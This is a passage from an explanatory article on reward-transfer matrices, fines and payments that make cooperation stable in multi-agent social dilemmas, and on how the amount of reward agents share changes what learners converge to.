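| From player 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| From player 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| From player 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A programmer who applied **r′** = **Tr** to this table would pay player 1 three quarters of its own reward and a quarter of player 3's. Player 1's choice has no effect on player 3's reward, so player 1 would gain by defecting, and the matrix would seem not to work. (The conference summary and a later part of the full paper reverse the direction of the ring, so the matrices printed there are mirror images of this one.)

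In the even version, choosing who gives to whom does not let every player keep more of its own reward. A player that defects gains 1 and reduces each of the other players' rewards by 1.5, so it cooperates only if the share it keeps is at most 1.5 times the sum of its shares in the others' rewards. It can therefore keep at most 3/5 of its column total. Each of the three rows adds up to 1, so the columns together add up to 3, and at least one column must total 1 or less. The player with that column can keep at most 3/5, so *g\** equals *s\**. Each player can give a fifth of its reward to each of the other two, or two fifths to one of them in a circle, which halves the number of transfers.

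### The linear program

For games without such a simple structure, Willis and colleagues use a linear program. This is a problem of maximising a quantity subject to constraints in which the unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together, and standard software can solve it. The unknowns here are the entries of **T** and an extra number *z*. The program makes *z* as large as possible subject to four sets of constraints:

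1. Every diagonal entry is at least *z*.
2. Every entry is between 0 and 1.
3. Every row adds up to 1.
4. No agent gains by switching from cooperating to defecting, whatever the others do.

Maximising *z* under the first constraint maximises the smallest diagonal entry, and the result is *g\**. The last constraint extends the test for equal exchange. If agent *i* gains *a* by defecting and each other agent *k* loses ℓₖ, the constraint is

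*t*ᵢᵢ · *a* ≤ the sum of *t*ₖᵢ · ℓₖ over all the other agents.

Under equal exchange, every loss has the same weight, so their sum *L* is enough. Here each loss has its own weight, so the program needs each agent's loss separately.

The shortcut of ignoring switches that bring the defector no gain is also no longer safe, because it relied on each agent holding at least as large a share of its own reward as of any other agent's. In an unequal pattern, an agent may hold a larger share of another's reward than of its own, and might then defect to benefit the other even when this lowers its own reward. The program must therefore check every switch.

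A solution always exists, and *g\** is never lower than *s\**, since equal exchange is one of the patterns allowed in the program. As with *s\**, the solution leaves some agents indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Mixing a small amount of the matrix with 1/*n* in every cell into the solution makes cooperation strictly better in every case, and agents then keep only slightly less than *g\**.

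### Who affects whom

Willis and colleagues build larger games by placing players on a network. Each player plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt with the players it is linked to and must choose the same action in all its games. They use four networks:

- **Ring:** each player's reward depends on its own action and that of one neighbour.
- **Even:** everyone plays everyone else and averages the results, as in the four-player Chicken earlier.
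- **Distance-weighted:** everyone plays everyone else around a circle. Games between immediate neighbours count for one half, games between players two places apart for one quarter, and so on.
- **One central player:** the centre, which Willis and colleagues call the tycoon, plays everyone and earns the sum of its rewards. The others play only the centre.

*s\** is the same on all four networks because the network does not change the ratio between a defector's gain and the others' loss. The table gives *s\** and *g\** for the payoffs used so far. Willis and colleagues give only the limiting value for the distance-weighted network, and the values for 3 and 10 agents follow from the same inequalities.

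| | Prisoner's Dilemma, 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Chicken or Stag Hunt, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s\**, any network | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| *g\**, ring | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| *g\**, distance-weighted | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| *g\**, even | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| *g\**, one central player | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A share of another agent's reward deters an agent from defecting only to the extent that its own choices affect that reward. In a ring of any size, a defector reduces one neighbour's reward by 3, so a quarter share of that neighbour's reward is enough to deter it. In the even network with 100 agents, a defector gains 1 but reduces each other agent's reward by only 3/99. Even if it held all of several other agents' rewards, it would lose little through them. To make cooperation stable, agents can therefore keep only a tiny part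 of their own rewards, however they divide the rest.

The distance-weighted network lies between these two. With many players, the weights of a player's games add up to 2, so a defector gains 2 and reduces each immediate neighbour's reward by 1.5. If every player splits the reward it gives away between its two immediate neighbours, each player cooperates when 2*g* ≤ 1.5(1 − *g*), or *g* ≤ 3/7. More distant players also benefit from a player's cooperation, but they do not have to give it any reward because its immediate neighbours give enough.

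With one central player, many agents need a stake in the same reward. Suppose each player keeps a fraction *g* of its own reward. An outer player gains 1 by defecting and reduces the centre's reward by 3, so it needs at least *g*/3 of the centre's reward to have no incentive to defect. In a group of 100, the 99 outer players need a total of at least 33*g*. The centre can give away only 1 − *g*, so *g* can be at most 1/34.

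According to the conference summary, *g\** stays stable when agents mainly affect a few neighbours and tends to zero when the number of connections grows with the group. This is true of these networks, but not of every game in which everyone affects everyone. If a cooperator gives up 1 and *each* of the others gains 3, *g\** and *s\** both stay at 3/4 for a group of any size.

Willis and colleagues also suggest that the best matrices may tend to be sparse, with each agent giving to only a few others. That would help in practice, because every transfer has to be negotiated and enforced. However, they have shown this only for a few regular networks.

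### An irregular game and the cost of solving it

Willis and colleagues also test their program on the three-player game without a pattern. Its *s\** is 0.364, and its *g\**, with transfers that differ from pair to pair, is higher at 0.487.

Player 1's temptation to defect alongside player 3, which set *s\**, no longer sets the limit. When player 2 leaves full cooperation, it gains 3 and costs player 1 7, while player 3 loses nothing. When player 3 leaves, it gains 5 and costs player 1 8, while player 2 loses nothing. Only player 1 can give the other two a reason to stay, and it must do so from a single reward. If everyone keeps *g*, player 1 has to give 3*g*/7 to player 2 and 5*g*/8 to player 3. Together with the share it keeps, this must not exceed its whole reward:

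*g* + 3*g*/7 + 5*g*/8 ≤ 1, so *g* ≤ 56/115 = 0.487.

When player 3 defects, player 1 gains 7 by defecting too, and the other two lose 4 each. To stop player 1 from defecting, players 2 and 3 must give it shares of their rewards that total 0.852. They have 1.026 to give, so they can choose who receives the remaining 0.174. In Willis and colleagues' matrix, they each give 0.426 of their reward to player 1 and 0.087 to each other. When all three players cooperate, the matrix changes their rewards from 9, 6 and 7 to 9.92, 5.41 and 6.67.

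The program needs one constraint for each possible switch, so the number of constraints grows exponentially, from 1,024 with 8 players to more than a million with 17. On a laptop, Willis and colleagues solved a test game in 0.02 seconds with 8 players, 0.71 seconds with 12 and 85.77 seconds with 17. They say the time roughly triples with each added player, though their figures show an average increase of about 2.5 times. At that average rate, 20 players would take over 20 minutes and 30 players nearly six months.

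The payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players, so a faster solver would not remove the problem. For 30 players, the table has about 30 billion entries. Larger games are manageable only if they have a structure to exploit. In the ring, for example, each row of the matrix is a shifted copy of the row above, so there are only *n* unknowns.

Checking a matrix is much easier than finding one, and the matrix printed for five players, where the paper gives a *g\** of 0.471, fails the check. In the game used for the timings, each player has a weight equal to its number, defecting doubles that weight, and players divide the total reward in proportion to their weights. When all five cooperate, the total is 15 and player 5 receives 5. If player 5 defects, the total falls to 14.4, and it receives half, or 7.2. Under the printed matrix, it keeps 1.04 of this gain of 2.2 but bears only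 0.24 of the others' losses. It would therefore defect, so either the matrix or the description of the game must contain a mistake. The timings are still informative because they depend mainly on the number of constraints.

### When the best outcome needs a defector

Unequal transfers can also assign agents different roles, which is what the players need in the three-player game mentioned earlier, where welfare is highest when exactly one of them defects. Willis and colleagues call it Too Many Cooks in Prison. It has the payoffs of the even three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, except that everyone loses 1 if all three choose the same action:

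| Number of defectors | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 |

One possible interpretation is a society where people decide whether to pay their taxes. Public projects are worth more than private spending at first, but a government with too much revenue wastes some of it.

Without transfers, defecting is never worse than cooperating and usually better. Under equal exchange at 3/5, exactly one player defects in equilibrium, and it could be any of the three. The defector ends up with 3 and the two cooperators with 2 each, so each player would like to be the defector. If two defect, they get 2 each and the remaining cooperator gets 1.

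Players who can observe a common random signal could let it name the defector, and equal exchange at 3/5 would then be enough. Without a signal, they can agree on the roles in advance and choose transfers that make each role dominant. If player 1 is to defect, the best matrix is:

| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From player 1 | 3/11 | 4/11 | 4/11 |
| From player 2 | 0 | 3/11 | 8/11 |
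| From player 3 | 0 | 8/11 | 3/11 |

Player 1 receives no share of the others' rewards because its role, defecting, must be dominant even in the unlikely case that both of them defect. In that case, player 1 earns 0 whatever it does, but the others earn 2.5 each if it cooperates and nothing if it defects. With any share of their rewards, player 1 would therefore cooperate.

Players 2 and 3 must each prefer to cooperate even if player 1 cooperates too. A player that leaves full cooperation gains 2 points and lowers each other player's reward by half a point, so its shares in the others' rewards must add up to at least four times the share *g* it keeps of its own. Players 2 and 3 therefore need shares totalling at least 8*g*. The three players together can give away 3(1 − *g*), and setting this equal to 8*g* gives *g\** = 3/11.

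The transfers solve the coordination problem by leaving the cooperators better off than the defector. Player 1, the defector, earns 4 in the game but keeps only 1.09, while players 2 and 3 end up with 2.95 each. Every player wanted to be the defector before the contract but would prefer to be a cooperator under it. The players' difficulty is now agreeing on who takes which row of the matrix, rather than choosing actions.

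### Surplus reward

Sometimes an agent has to give up reward that no other agent needs as an incentive. It cannot keep this surplus, since a larger stake in its own reward would tempt it to defect. Each row must add up to 1, so the surplus has to go to another agent.

The surplus can be large in the network with one central player. When ten players play the Prisoner's Dilemma on this network, each keeps a quarter of its reward, and an outer player needs to give only a twelfth to the centre. The remaining two thirds of its reward is surplus. If all cooperate, the centre earns 27 in the game and each outer player earns 3. If the outer players give their whole surplus to the centre, everyone has these same amounts after transfers. If they divide it among the other outer players instead, the centre has 9 and each outer player has 5. *g\** is 1/4 in both cases.

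Willis and colleagues explain surplus with the Prisoner's Dilemma mentioned earlier, in which one player's payoffs are three times as large. Call this the large player and the other the small player. (The ε in the table is the small deduction that keeps the game a social dilemma. Strictly, the large player's payoff for mutual defection needs one too.)

| | Small player cooperates | Small player defects |
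|---|---|---|
| Large player cooperates | 9, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Large player defects | 12 − ε, 0 | 3, 1 |

When the large player defects, it gains about 3 and the small player loses 3. The large player therefore cooperates only if its share of the small player's reward is about as large as the share it keeps of its own. This limits both players to keeping one half. When the small player defects, it gains only 1 and the large player loses 9, so the small player needs only 1/18 of the large player's reward to cooperate. The large player keeps 1/2 and must give 1/18, which leaves a surplus of 4/9. With only two players, the surplus can go only to the small player, and both end up with 6.

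An equal split is fair in one sense, but as Willis and colleagues note, the large player might object that it gave up a threefold advantage. They describe a contract that it might propose instead, in which it keeps two thirds of its reward and the small player keeps everything. Defecting is then dominant for the large player and cooperating is dominant for the small one. They end up with 8 and 4, less a small fraction of ε. (The paper calls this a ratio of three to one, but its own table gives two to one.)

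Total welfare under this contract is only ε below the maximum. The large player could keep as much as 8/9 before the small player preferred to defect. Accepting this negligible loss therefore raises the smallest share that anyone keeps from 1/2 to 8/9.

Willis and colleagues also propose giving the surplus to an imaginary extra player, the "lawyer", who redistributes it among those who cooperated, using a rule agreed in advance. In the example, the two players have 6 and 2 after the necessary transfers, and the lawyer has 4. If the rule is that the large player should end up with twice as much as the small one, the lawyer gives 2 to each when both cooperate, which brings them to 8 and 4. The large player recovers part of its surplus without being tempted to defect, because a defector gets nothing from the lawyer.

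Applying an ordinary reward transfer matrix requires knowing only what each agent earned, but in this solution the lawyer must also know who cooperated. Telling who did is easy in a game with two actions and much harder when cooperation is a matter of degree.

### Volume, fairness and change

*g\** depends only on the agent that keeps the smallest share, so it does not measure how much reward changes hands in total. Willis and colleagues suggest that their method minimises the cost of transfers, but this is true only if the cost depends on the largest share that any agent gives away. In the example with a large and a small player, if each keeps half, the large player hands over 4.5 and the small player 1.5, for a total of 6. If the large player kept 90 per cent and the small player 10 per cent, cooperating would still be in both players' interest and only 3.6 would change hands, but the small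 player would end up with 1.2 out of a total of 12. A designer can minimise the total transferred by keeping the same constraints and changing what the linear program optimises, but may also have to set a minimum income for each agent.

Willis and colleagues leave fairness to later work. They suggest measuring it separately, for instance with the Shapley value, which credits each member of a group with its average contribution across the different orders in which members could join. Equal incomes are not always a suitable target. *Fairness over Equality* examined learning agents that are penalized when their rewards differ from those of others. If the agents have unequal opportunities, such penalties can encourage those with lower rewards to defect to close the gap. The paper proposes comparing agents by where their rewards lie between the lowest and highest that each could earn. By this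 measure, the original payoffs of 9 and 3 for mutual cooperation are already equal, since each is three quarters of the most that player could earn. The split of 6 and 6 gives the large player half of its maximum and the small player one and a half times its maximum.

The matrix is also fixed before play begins. Like an equal exchange, it remains valid if all payoffs rise or fall in the same proportion, but it may fail if one agent's payoffs change relative to the others'. For example, if one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma triple, a contract that let both players keep just under three quarters of their rewards no longer stops that player from defecting. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses changing payoffs by having agents exchange differences in reward instead of fixed amounts, so that the incentives grow and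 shrink with the rewards.

A change in the number of agents requires a new matrix. If a newcomer joins a ring, everyone can still keep three quarters of their reward, and only one existing member has to give reward to somebody new. In the even network, every member has to give up more, so all the existing contracts need revision. For example, when a group grows from 10 to 11 agents, the share each can keep in the Prisoner's Dilemma falls from 25 to 23 per cent.

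The linear program also requires a complete payoff table, which is not available for a game with many steps. For such games, Willis and colleagues train the agents at different levels of exchange to estimate a single value of *s* for all of them. A full transfer matrix for seven agents would require choosing 42 values instead of one. Learning algorithms can adjust such a matrix by gradient descent, but finding the *g\** of a Markov game remains an open problem.

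## Paying for cooperative actions instead of sharing results

Reward exchange and transfer matrices depend only on what agents earn. If the agents or an observer can also see who cooperated, they can attach payments to the actions themselves. Less reward may then need to be transferred, and how much less depends on what they can observe.

In the opening Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains an agent 1 and costs its partner 3. Each of the four schemes below makes cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner does. The amounts, calculated here from the payoffs, are the smallest that achieve this. Making cooperating strictly better requires slightly larger amounts.

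| Scheme | What must be observed | Both cooperate | One defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at *s* = 3/4 | Rewards | Each hands over 0.75 | The defector hands over 1 |
| Each pays the other 1 for cooperating | Each agent's action | Each hands over 1 | The defector hands over 1 |
| A lone defector pays the cooperator a fine of 1 | The combination of actions | Nothing changes hands | The defector hands over 1 |
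| An outsider adds 1 to each cooperator's reward | Each agent's action | The outsider pays 2 | The outsider pays 1 |

The first three schemes produce the same final rewards. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 1. In all three, the only transfer that doesn't cancel out is the 1 that a lone defector gives up.

The same is true of every symmetric two-player dilemma. In the earlier notation, exchange moves a net (1 − *s*)(*T* − *S*) from a lone defector to the cooperator. To make cooperation dominant, this transfer must be at least *T* − *R* to remove greed and at least *P* − *S* to remove fear. If *F* is the larger of these two amounts, a fine of *F* has the same effect as exchange at *s\**. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, *F* is 1.

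### How large a payment can be

A payment for cooperating must at least cover what the recipient would gain by defecting, and the payer has no reason to offer more than it gains from the other's cooperation. In the opening game, the payment can be anywhere from 1 to 3. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) gives an example in which two agents can each contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3, so each earns 2 when both contribute. An agent that stops contributing gains 2 and reduces the other's payoff by 3. The payment must therefore be between 2 and 3, and any amount above 2 is more than is needed to keep the agent contributing.

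The minimum payment is higher if cooperation must be dominant and not just an equilibrium. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) uses a game in which player 2 earns 52 from mutual cooperation, 60 from defecting alone, 24 from mutual defection and 8 from cooperating alone. Player 1 must pay 8 to offset player 2's gain from defecting against a cooperator (greed), but 16 to also offset its loss from cooperating with a defector (fear). Player 1 could afford either payment, since player 2's cooperation raises player 1's reward from 8 to 40.

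Charness and colleagues also set out conditions, proved by Qin, for the payments players would offer if each chose its own before play. In this game, player 1 would offer between 8 and 16, and player 2 between 12 and 20. Players who choose their own payments may therefore offer too little to make cooperation a dominant strategy. If they offer 12 and 16, for example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

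The payment needed to make an agent cooperate does not have to grow with the group, unlike the share of reward it must give away under reward exchange. Suppose 100 agents play the game in which each cooperator gives up 1 and the others divide a benefit of 3. Exchange makes cooperation stable only if each agent keeps no more than 3 per cent of its reward. A payment for cooperating needs to be only 1, or about 0.01 from each of the other 99 agents. When all cooperate, each agent pays out 1 of the 3 it gets from the others and receives 1 back.

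Payments for actions can also leave unequal rewards unchanged. In the game with a large and a small player, equal exchange required each to keep half, so rewards of 9 and 3 became 6 and 6. If a lone defector instead pays the other player a fine of 3, cooperation is dominant for both players, and they keep their 9 and 3. No surplus arises, because neither player pays when both cooperate.

### Promises that nobody has to keep

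An outsider who can add rewards but not take any away is in a weaker position. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz 2011, first published in 2004) examines how much such an outsider must spend. The outsider promises each player a non-negative payment for each possible outcome. The paper assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The promises are a *k*-implementation of a set of outcomes if players who avoid dominated strategies always end up in that set and the outsider then pays at most *k*.

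The promised payments can be much larger than *k*. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6, and one alone on the slow one earns 4. If both choose the same provider, each earns half as much. The outsider promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast provider is then dominant for agent 1, and choosing the slow one is dominant for agent 2, so they choose different providers and the outsider pays nothing.

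Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that, for a single target outcome in a finite game, the lowest possible *k* is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by being the only one to deviate from the target. The outsider pays each player this gain at the target and promises enough in every other outcome to make the target action dominant. Those other promises cost nothing because the players never reach those outcomes. An outcome therefore costs nothing to implement if and only if it is already a Nash equilibrium.

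The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken therefore each require a total payment of 2, and Stag Hunt requires none. In Stag Hunt, promising slightly more than 1 to anyone who cooperates alone removes the fear of doing so, so nobody ends up cooperating alone and the payment is never made. Removing the same fear through exchange required exchanging more than a third of all rewards. In the three-player game without a pattern, the total payment is 8, because players 2 and 3 could gain 3 and 5 by leaving full cooperation. Player 1's temptation to defect alongside player 3 does not add to this total, although it alone determined *s\** in that game.

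An outsider therefore pays no more to make cooperation dominant than to make it an equilibrium. This holds only if, as Monderer and Tennenholtz assume, the outsider can see which actions the players chose and the players believe that it will pay. The players' belief matters because they cannot test a promise that never comes due. The outsider also pays for players' mistakes. If agent 1 in the example accidentally chooses the slow provider, the outsider owes agent 2 the promised 10.

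### Adjustments that balance

Polevoy and Dziubiński remove this risk by financing every subsidy with a fine. Polevoy and Dziubiński, in *Fair, Individually Rational and Cheap Adjustment*, published in 2022, consider a planner who wants to make a chosen outcome strictly dominant by adjusting payoffs. They impose three conditions:

- **Budget balance** (they call it implementability): the adjustments add up to zero in every outcome, including those that the planner does not expect.
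- **Fairness:** added up over all outcomes, the adjustments are the same for every player, and a player who takes the desired action never receives less than another player does.
- **Individual rationality:** added up over all outcomes, no player's adjustments are negative, and a player who takes the desired action never has to pay.

They prove that such an adjustment exists for any finite game and any target. For two players, their construction leaves the target outcome unadjusted and makes a player who deviates alone pay the one who complied. The fine in the first table is the simplest case. In their own Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector earns 5 instead of 4, the fine must exceed 2.

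Polevoy and Dziubiński look for the adjustment that meets these conditions with the smallest "general transfer", the sum of all payments and receipts across all outcomes. A fine of *F* in a game with two actions has a general transfer of 4*F*, so the opening game needs just over 4. Nobody pays or receives anything if everybody complies, so the general transfer measures how much the planner must alter the payoff table, not what the players should expect to pay.

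According to their second theorem, the construction has the smallest possible general transfer for two players. This is true in symmetric games with two actions, but not always when the players differ. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 8, and that when one player defects alone, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection gives player 1 7 and player 2 1. The construction needs fines above 7, for a general transfer above 28. The planner could instead fine player 1 4 and player 2 6 for defecting alone, and have player 1 pay 2 to player 2 if both defect. Cooperation is then strictly dominant, all three conditions hold, and the general transfer is 24.

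Individual rationality is also weaker here than the name suggests. It compares a player's reward in the same outcome with and without the adjustment, not the target outcome with what would have happened otherwise. A planner could therefore pick a target that leaves some players worse off than they would otherwise have been. In a social dilemma, moving everyone from mutual defection to mutual cooperation cannot do this, because every player prefers mutual cooperation.

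Polevoy and Dziubiński show that the planner only needs to know an upper limit on how much any player can change its own reward by switching actions, not the exact payoffs, since a fine above that limit always works. This is a practical advantage over reward exchange when rewards are private but actions are visible. For example, a city can see which station a commuter uses without knowing what the trip is worth to them.

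### When one share is better than a list of payments

The cost of observing actions is that somebody has to define and list them. For *n* agents that can each cooperate or defect, the schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Terms to write | If one agent defects by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exchange | One share | The others receive part of whatever it earned |
| Payments for cooperating | A price for each agent and a rule for who pays | It forgoes its payment |
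| Balanced fines | Transfers for up to 2ⁿ outcomes | It compensates the others |
| An outsider's promises | Up to *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ amounts | The outsider may owe a payment that it never expected to make |

With ten agents, an outsider may need to specify 5,120 payment amounts. A game with many steps multiplies that number, because what counts as cooperating can change from one state to the next. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell write contracts over actions for Markov games, but Willis and colleagues object that an agent must then decide which contracts it would enter for every combination of actions in every state. If writing contracts is costly, the agent also bears that cost at every step. Under reward exchange, the agents make one agreement before play begins.

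Observation errors also affect the schemes differently. Suppose the observer in the opening game mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, one time in ten. Cooperating then raises an agent's chance of being paid from 10 to 90 per cent, instead of from 0 to 100, so the payment must rise from 1 to 1.25. Random errors in measuring rewards do not change *s\** as long as the errors average zero and the agents care only about their average reward.

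Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, proves a related result for an employer who knows the average outcome of each level of effort, but not how outcomes vary around it. For any contract, there is one that pays in proportion to outcomes and does at least as well for the employer in the worst case. The average payment under a proportional contract depends only on the average outcome, whereas the average payment from a bonus for reaching a target also depends on how outcomes vary around that average.

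A fine can penalize agents heavily for small mistakes. In the two-player commons, where each player should take a quarter of the resource, no partial exchange achieves the exact optimum. A fine of just over 1/16, paid by a player who takes any other amount while the other takes a quarter, makes taking a quarter dominant. The fine works because it applies in full to even the smallest deviation, which brings only a tiny gain. A player who takes 0.251 by accident gains about 0.00025 but pays more than 0.06, whereas under exchange the same mistake would reduce the player's reward by almost nothing.

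The strongest reason to share results is that nobody can list every harmful action in advance. A fine for exceeding a fishing quota does not stop a boat from cutting a rival's nets. Exchange at *s* = 3/4 between two boats deters any action, even one nobody foresaw, if the other boat loses more than three times what the acting boat gains. An action that gains one boat 2 while the other loses 5 would still be profitable. Only complete pooling removes every incentive to gain at the group's expense.

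Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, reach a similar conclusion about a designer who knows only some of the actions available to a team. If the team must divide exactly what it produces, a contract that gives each member a fixed share of the total offers the best guarantee. A 2017 draft of the paper shows how a more detailed scheme, a bonus for the member with the higher output, can fail. If each member can sabotage the other or claim credit for the other's work, the team may produce nothing in the only equilibrium. The result supports shares of the total, which correspond to *s* = 1/*n* when the shares are equal, but does not show that partial exchange is equally safe. Fixed shares also do not remove free riding in this model, where members bear the cost of their own effort. The guarantee is positive only if the known actions are productive enough.

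Sharing a single fraction of rewards therefore suits agents whose rewards are visible and who have many possible actions. It works especially well in a small group of equals, where little sharing is needed and the transfers cancel out. In a large or unequal group with a few easily recognised actions, payments or fines for those actions can secure cooperation with much smaller transfers.

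## How the amount shared changes what learners converge to

The thresholds computed so far settle which action pays better at a given level of exchange. They leave open how long learners take to find that action, whether they find it from every starting point, and how often they cooperate when their choices are partly random. Answering these questions requires a model of learning. The simplest is replicator dynamics, in which a share *x* of all choices are cooperative and *x* changes at the rate

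*x*(1 − *x*) · (average reward from cooperating − average reward from defecting).

The share *x* can stand for the fraction of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random, or for the probability that one learner cooperates when it trains against copies of itself. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes change slow when nearly everyone or almost no one cooperates. The equation comes from evolutionary biology and is also the continuous-time version of exponential weighting, a learning rule in the family that Giannou and colleagues studied. The results below for the three example games are calculated here from the games' payoffs, not taken from a paper.

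### The three example games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3 − 4*s* more than defecting, whatever the partner does. From any starting point, cooperation therefore takes over if *s* is below 3/4 and dies out if *s* is above 3/4. It takes over more slowly as *s* approaches 3/4 from below. Going from 1 per cent cooperation to 99 per cent takes about 9 units of time at *s* = 0.5, 46 at *s* = 0.7 and 230 at *s* = 0.74. The length of a unit depends on the learning rate, so only the ratios between these times are meaningful. An experimenter who stops training too soon could easily conclude that agents must share more than they need to.

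In Stag Hunt, the advantage of cooperating is 2 − 3*s* + 2*x*, which grows with the proportion of cooperators, *x*. Learners converge to cooperation if *x* starts above (3*s* − 2)/2 and to defection if it starts below. Without exchange (*s* = 1), this threshold is one half, as calculated earlier. More sharing lowers it, until at *s* = 2/3 any positive starting level of cooperation is enough.

In Chicken, the advantage of cooperating is 4 − 3*s* − 2*x*, which shrinks as the cooperative share *x* grows. The population settles where this advantage reaches zero, at *x* = (4 − 3*s*)/2. The cooperative share rises linearly from one half without exchange (*s* = 1) to one at *s* = 2/3.

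| *s* | Prisoner's Dilemma: final cooperation | Stag Hunt: starting cooperation needed | Chicken: final cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 100% | Any | 100% |

Sharing less than the threshold amount does not improve the average reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does so substantially in the other two games. In Chicken, for example, the average reward is 2 without exchange and 3 under full cooperation. If agents give away a fifth of their rewards (*s* = 0.8) instead of the threshold amount of a third, the average is 2.72, or 72 per cent of the possible improvement.

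The gradual rise in Chicken depends on random meetings in a large population. Two separate learners that always face each other will not both cooperate 80 per cent of the time. If one happens to cooperate slightly more, the other gains by cooperating less, and the difference grows until one always cooperates and the other always defects. This remains the outcome at every *s* above 2/3, with an average reward of 2.5. Both cooperate only when *s* is below 2/3. As *s* falls, the outcome therefore improves gradually in a large, randomly matched population but jumps at 2/3 for a fixed pair.

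### Noise and the margin it requires

Real learners also explore, make mistakes and estimate rewards imperfectly. A common way to model this is the softmax rule, under which an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the action's average reward and λ measures the agent's precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at λ = 5 it is about 150 times as likely to choose an action as one that earns one point less.

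In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a softmax learner cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λ(3 − 4*s*))).

At *s* = 3/4 this is exactly one half, however precise the learner is. To get more cooperation, agents must keep less than the threshold, and noisier learners need a wider margin:

| Precision λ | 90% cooperation | 95% cooperation | 99% cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *s* = 0.567 | *s* = 0.505 | Not reached by pooling everything |
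| 5 | *s* = 0.640 | *s* = 0.603 | *s* = 0.520 |
| 10 | *s* = 0.695 | *s* = 0.676 | *s* = 0.635 |

The calculation extends to other games. In the switch that determines *s\**, let *a* again be the gain from defecting and ℓ the average loss to each other agent. Cooperating is then better by (*a* + ℓ)(*s\** − *s*), so an agent cooperates with at least probability *q* in that situation if

*s\** − *s* ≥ ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) / (λ(*a* + ℓ)).

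For 95 per cent cooperation, the margin is about 3 divided by λ(*a* + ℓ). In the opening game, *a* + ℓ is 4, so a learner with precision λ = 5 should keep about 60 per cent of its reward instead of 75. Multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves *s\** unchanged but cuts the margin to a tenth, because the same noise then matters less. The margin therefore can't be worked out from *s\** alone.

In large groups, even pooling all rewards may not give agents a large enough advantage to cooperate reliably. In the game where each cooperator gives up 1 and the others divide a benefit of 3, pooling makes cooperating better by 2/*n* in a group of *n* agents. The advantage is 1 point with two agents but only 0.02 with 100, where a softmax learner with a precision of 5 cooperates just 52.5 per cent of the time. Sharing also makes each agent's reward vary with the others' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn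 that, with prosocial rewards, this can slow learning when an agent has little influence on the others. A direct payment for cooperating avoids both problems, since a payment of 2 gives a one-point advantage in a group of any size.

Noise has a different effect in the other two games. At *s* = 2/3 and a precision of 5, learners in Chicken cooperate 84 per cent of the time. In Stag Hunt they cooperate almost always, because their random attempts at cooperation get them out of mutual defection. With this much noise, the defecting outcome in Stag Hunt disappears once *s* falls below about 0.88, well before cooperation becomes dominant. Requiring dominance would therefore make these learners share far more than they need to.

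### When failed cooperation is costly

Noise helps in this Stag Hunt because cooperating alone is not much worse than defecting. In the harsher version that most experiments use, two players who hunt a stag together earn 2 each, a player who forages for mushrooms earns 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts alone is gored and earns a negative amount *r*. A lone hunter lowers the total, as in one earlier Stag Hunt, so again even a common team reward does not make hunting dominant.

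Exchange can still enlarge the basin of attraction for hunting together. Without it, a player hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*). When each player keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward, this threshold is multiplied by *s*. If hunting alone gives a reward of −6, an equal split lowers the threshold from 87.5 per cent to 43.75 per cent.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved a general result of this kind in 2017 for the prosocial agents described earlier. In any two-player Stag Hunt where hunting alone is the worst result, the basin of mutual hunting grows when either player becomes more prosocial, even if the other doesn't change. A sufficiently prosocial player will hunt even when it doubts that its partner will, and the partner then learns that hunting earns more. In their simulations, agents learned by policy gradient, which makes actions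 more likely when they earn more than usual. Making one agent in a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial.

A one-sided transfer affects the player who receives it. If hunting alone costs 6 and one agent gives away half its reward, the confidence its partner needs that the giver will hunt falls from 87.5 to about 58 per cent. The giver keeps only 1 of the 2 it earns from joint hunting, which is no better than foraging, so it has little reason to make the transfer alone.

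The benefit of one prosocial agent depended on its position in the network. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action to play against all its neighbours. On a star, making only the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five hunted. When all five were linked to one another, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

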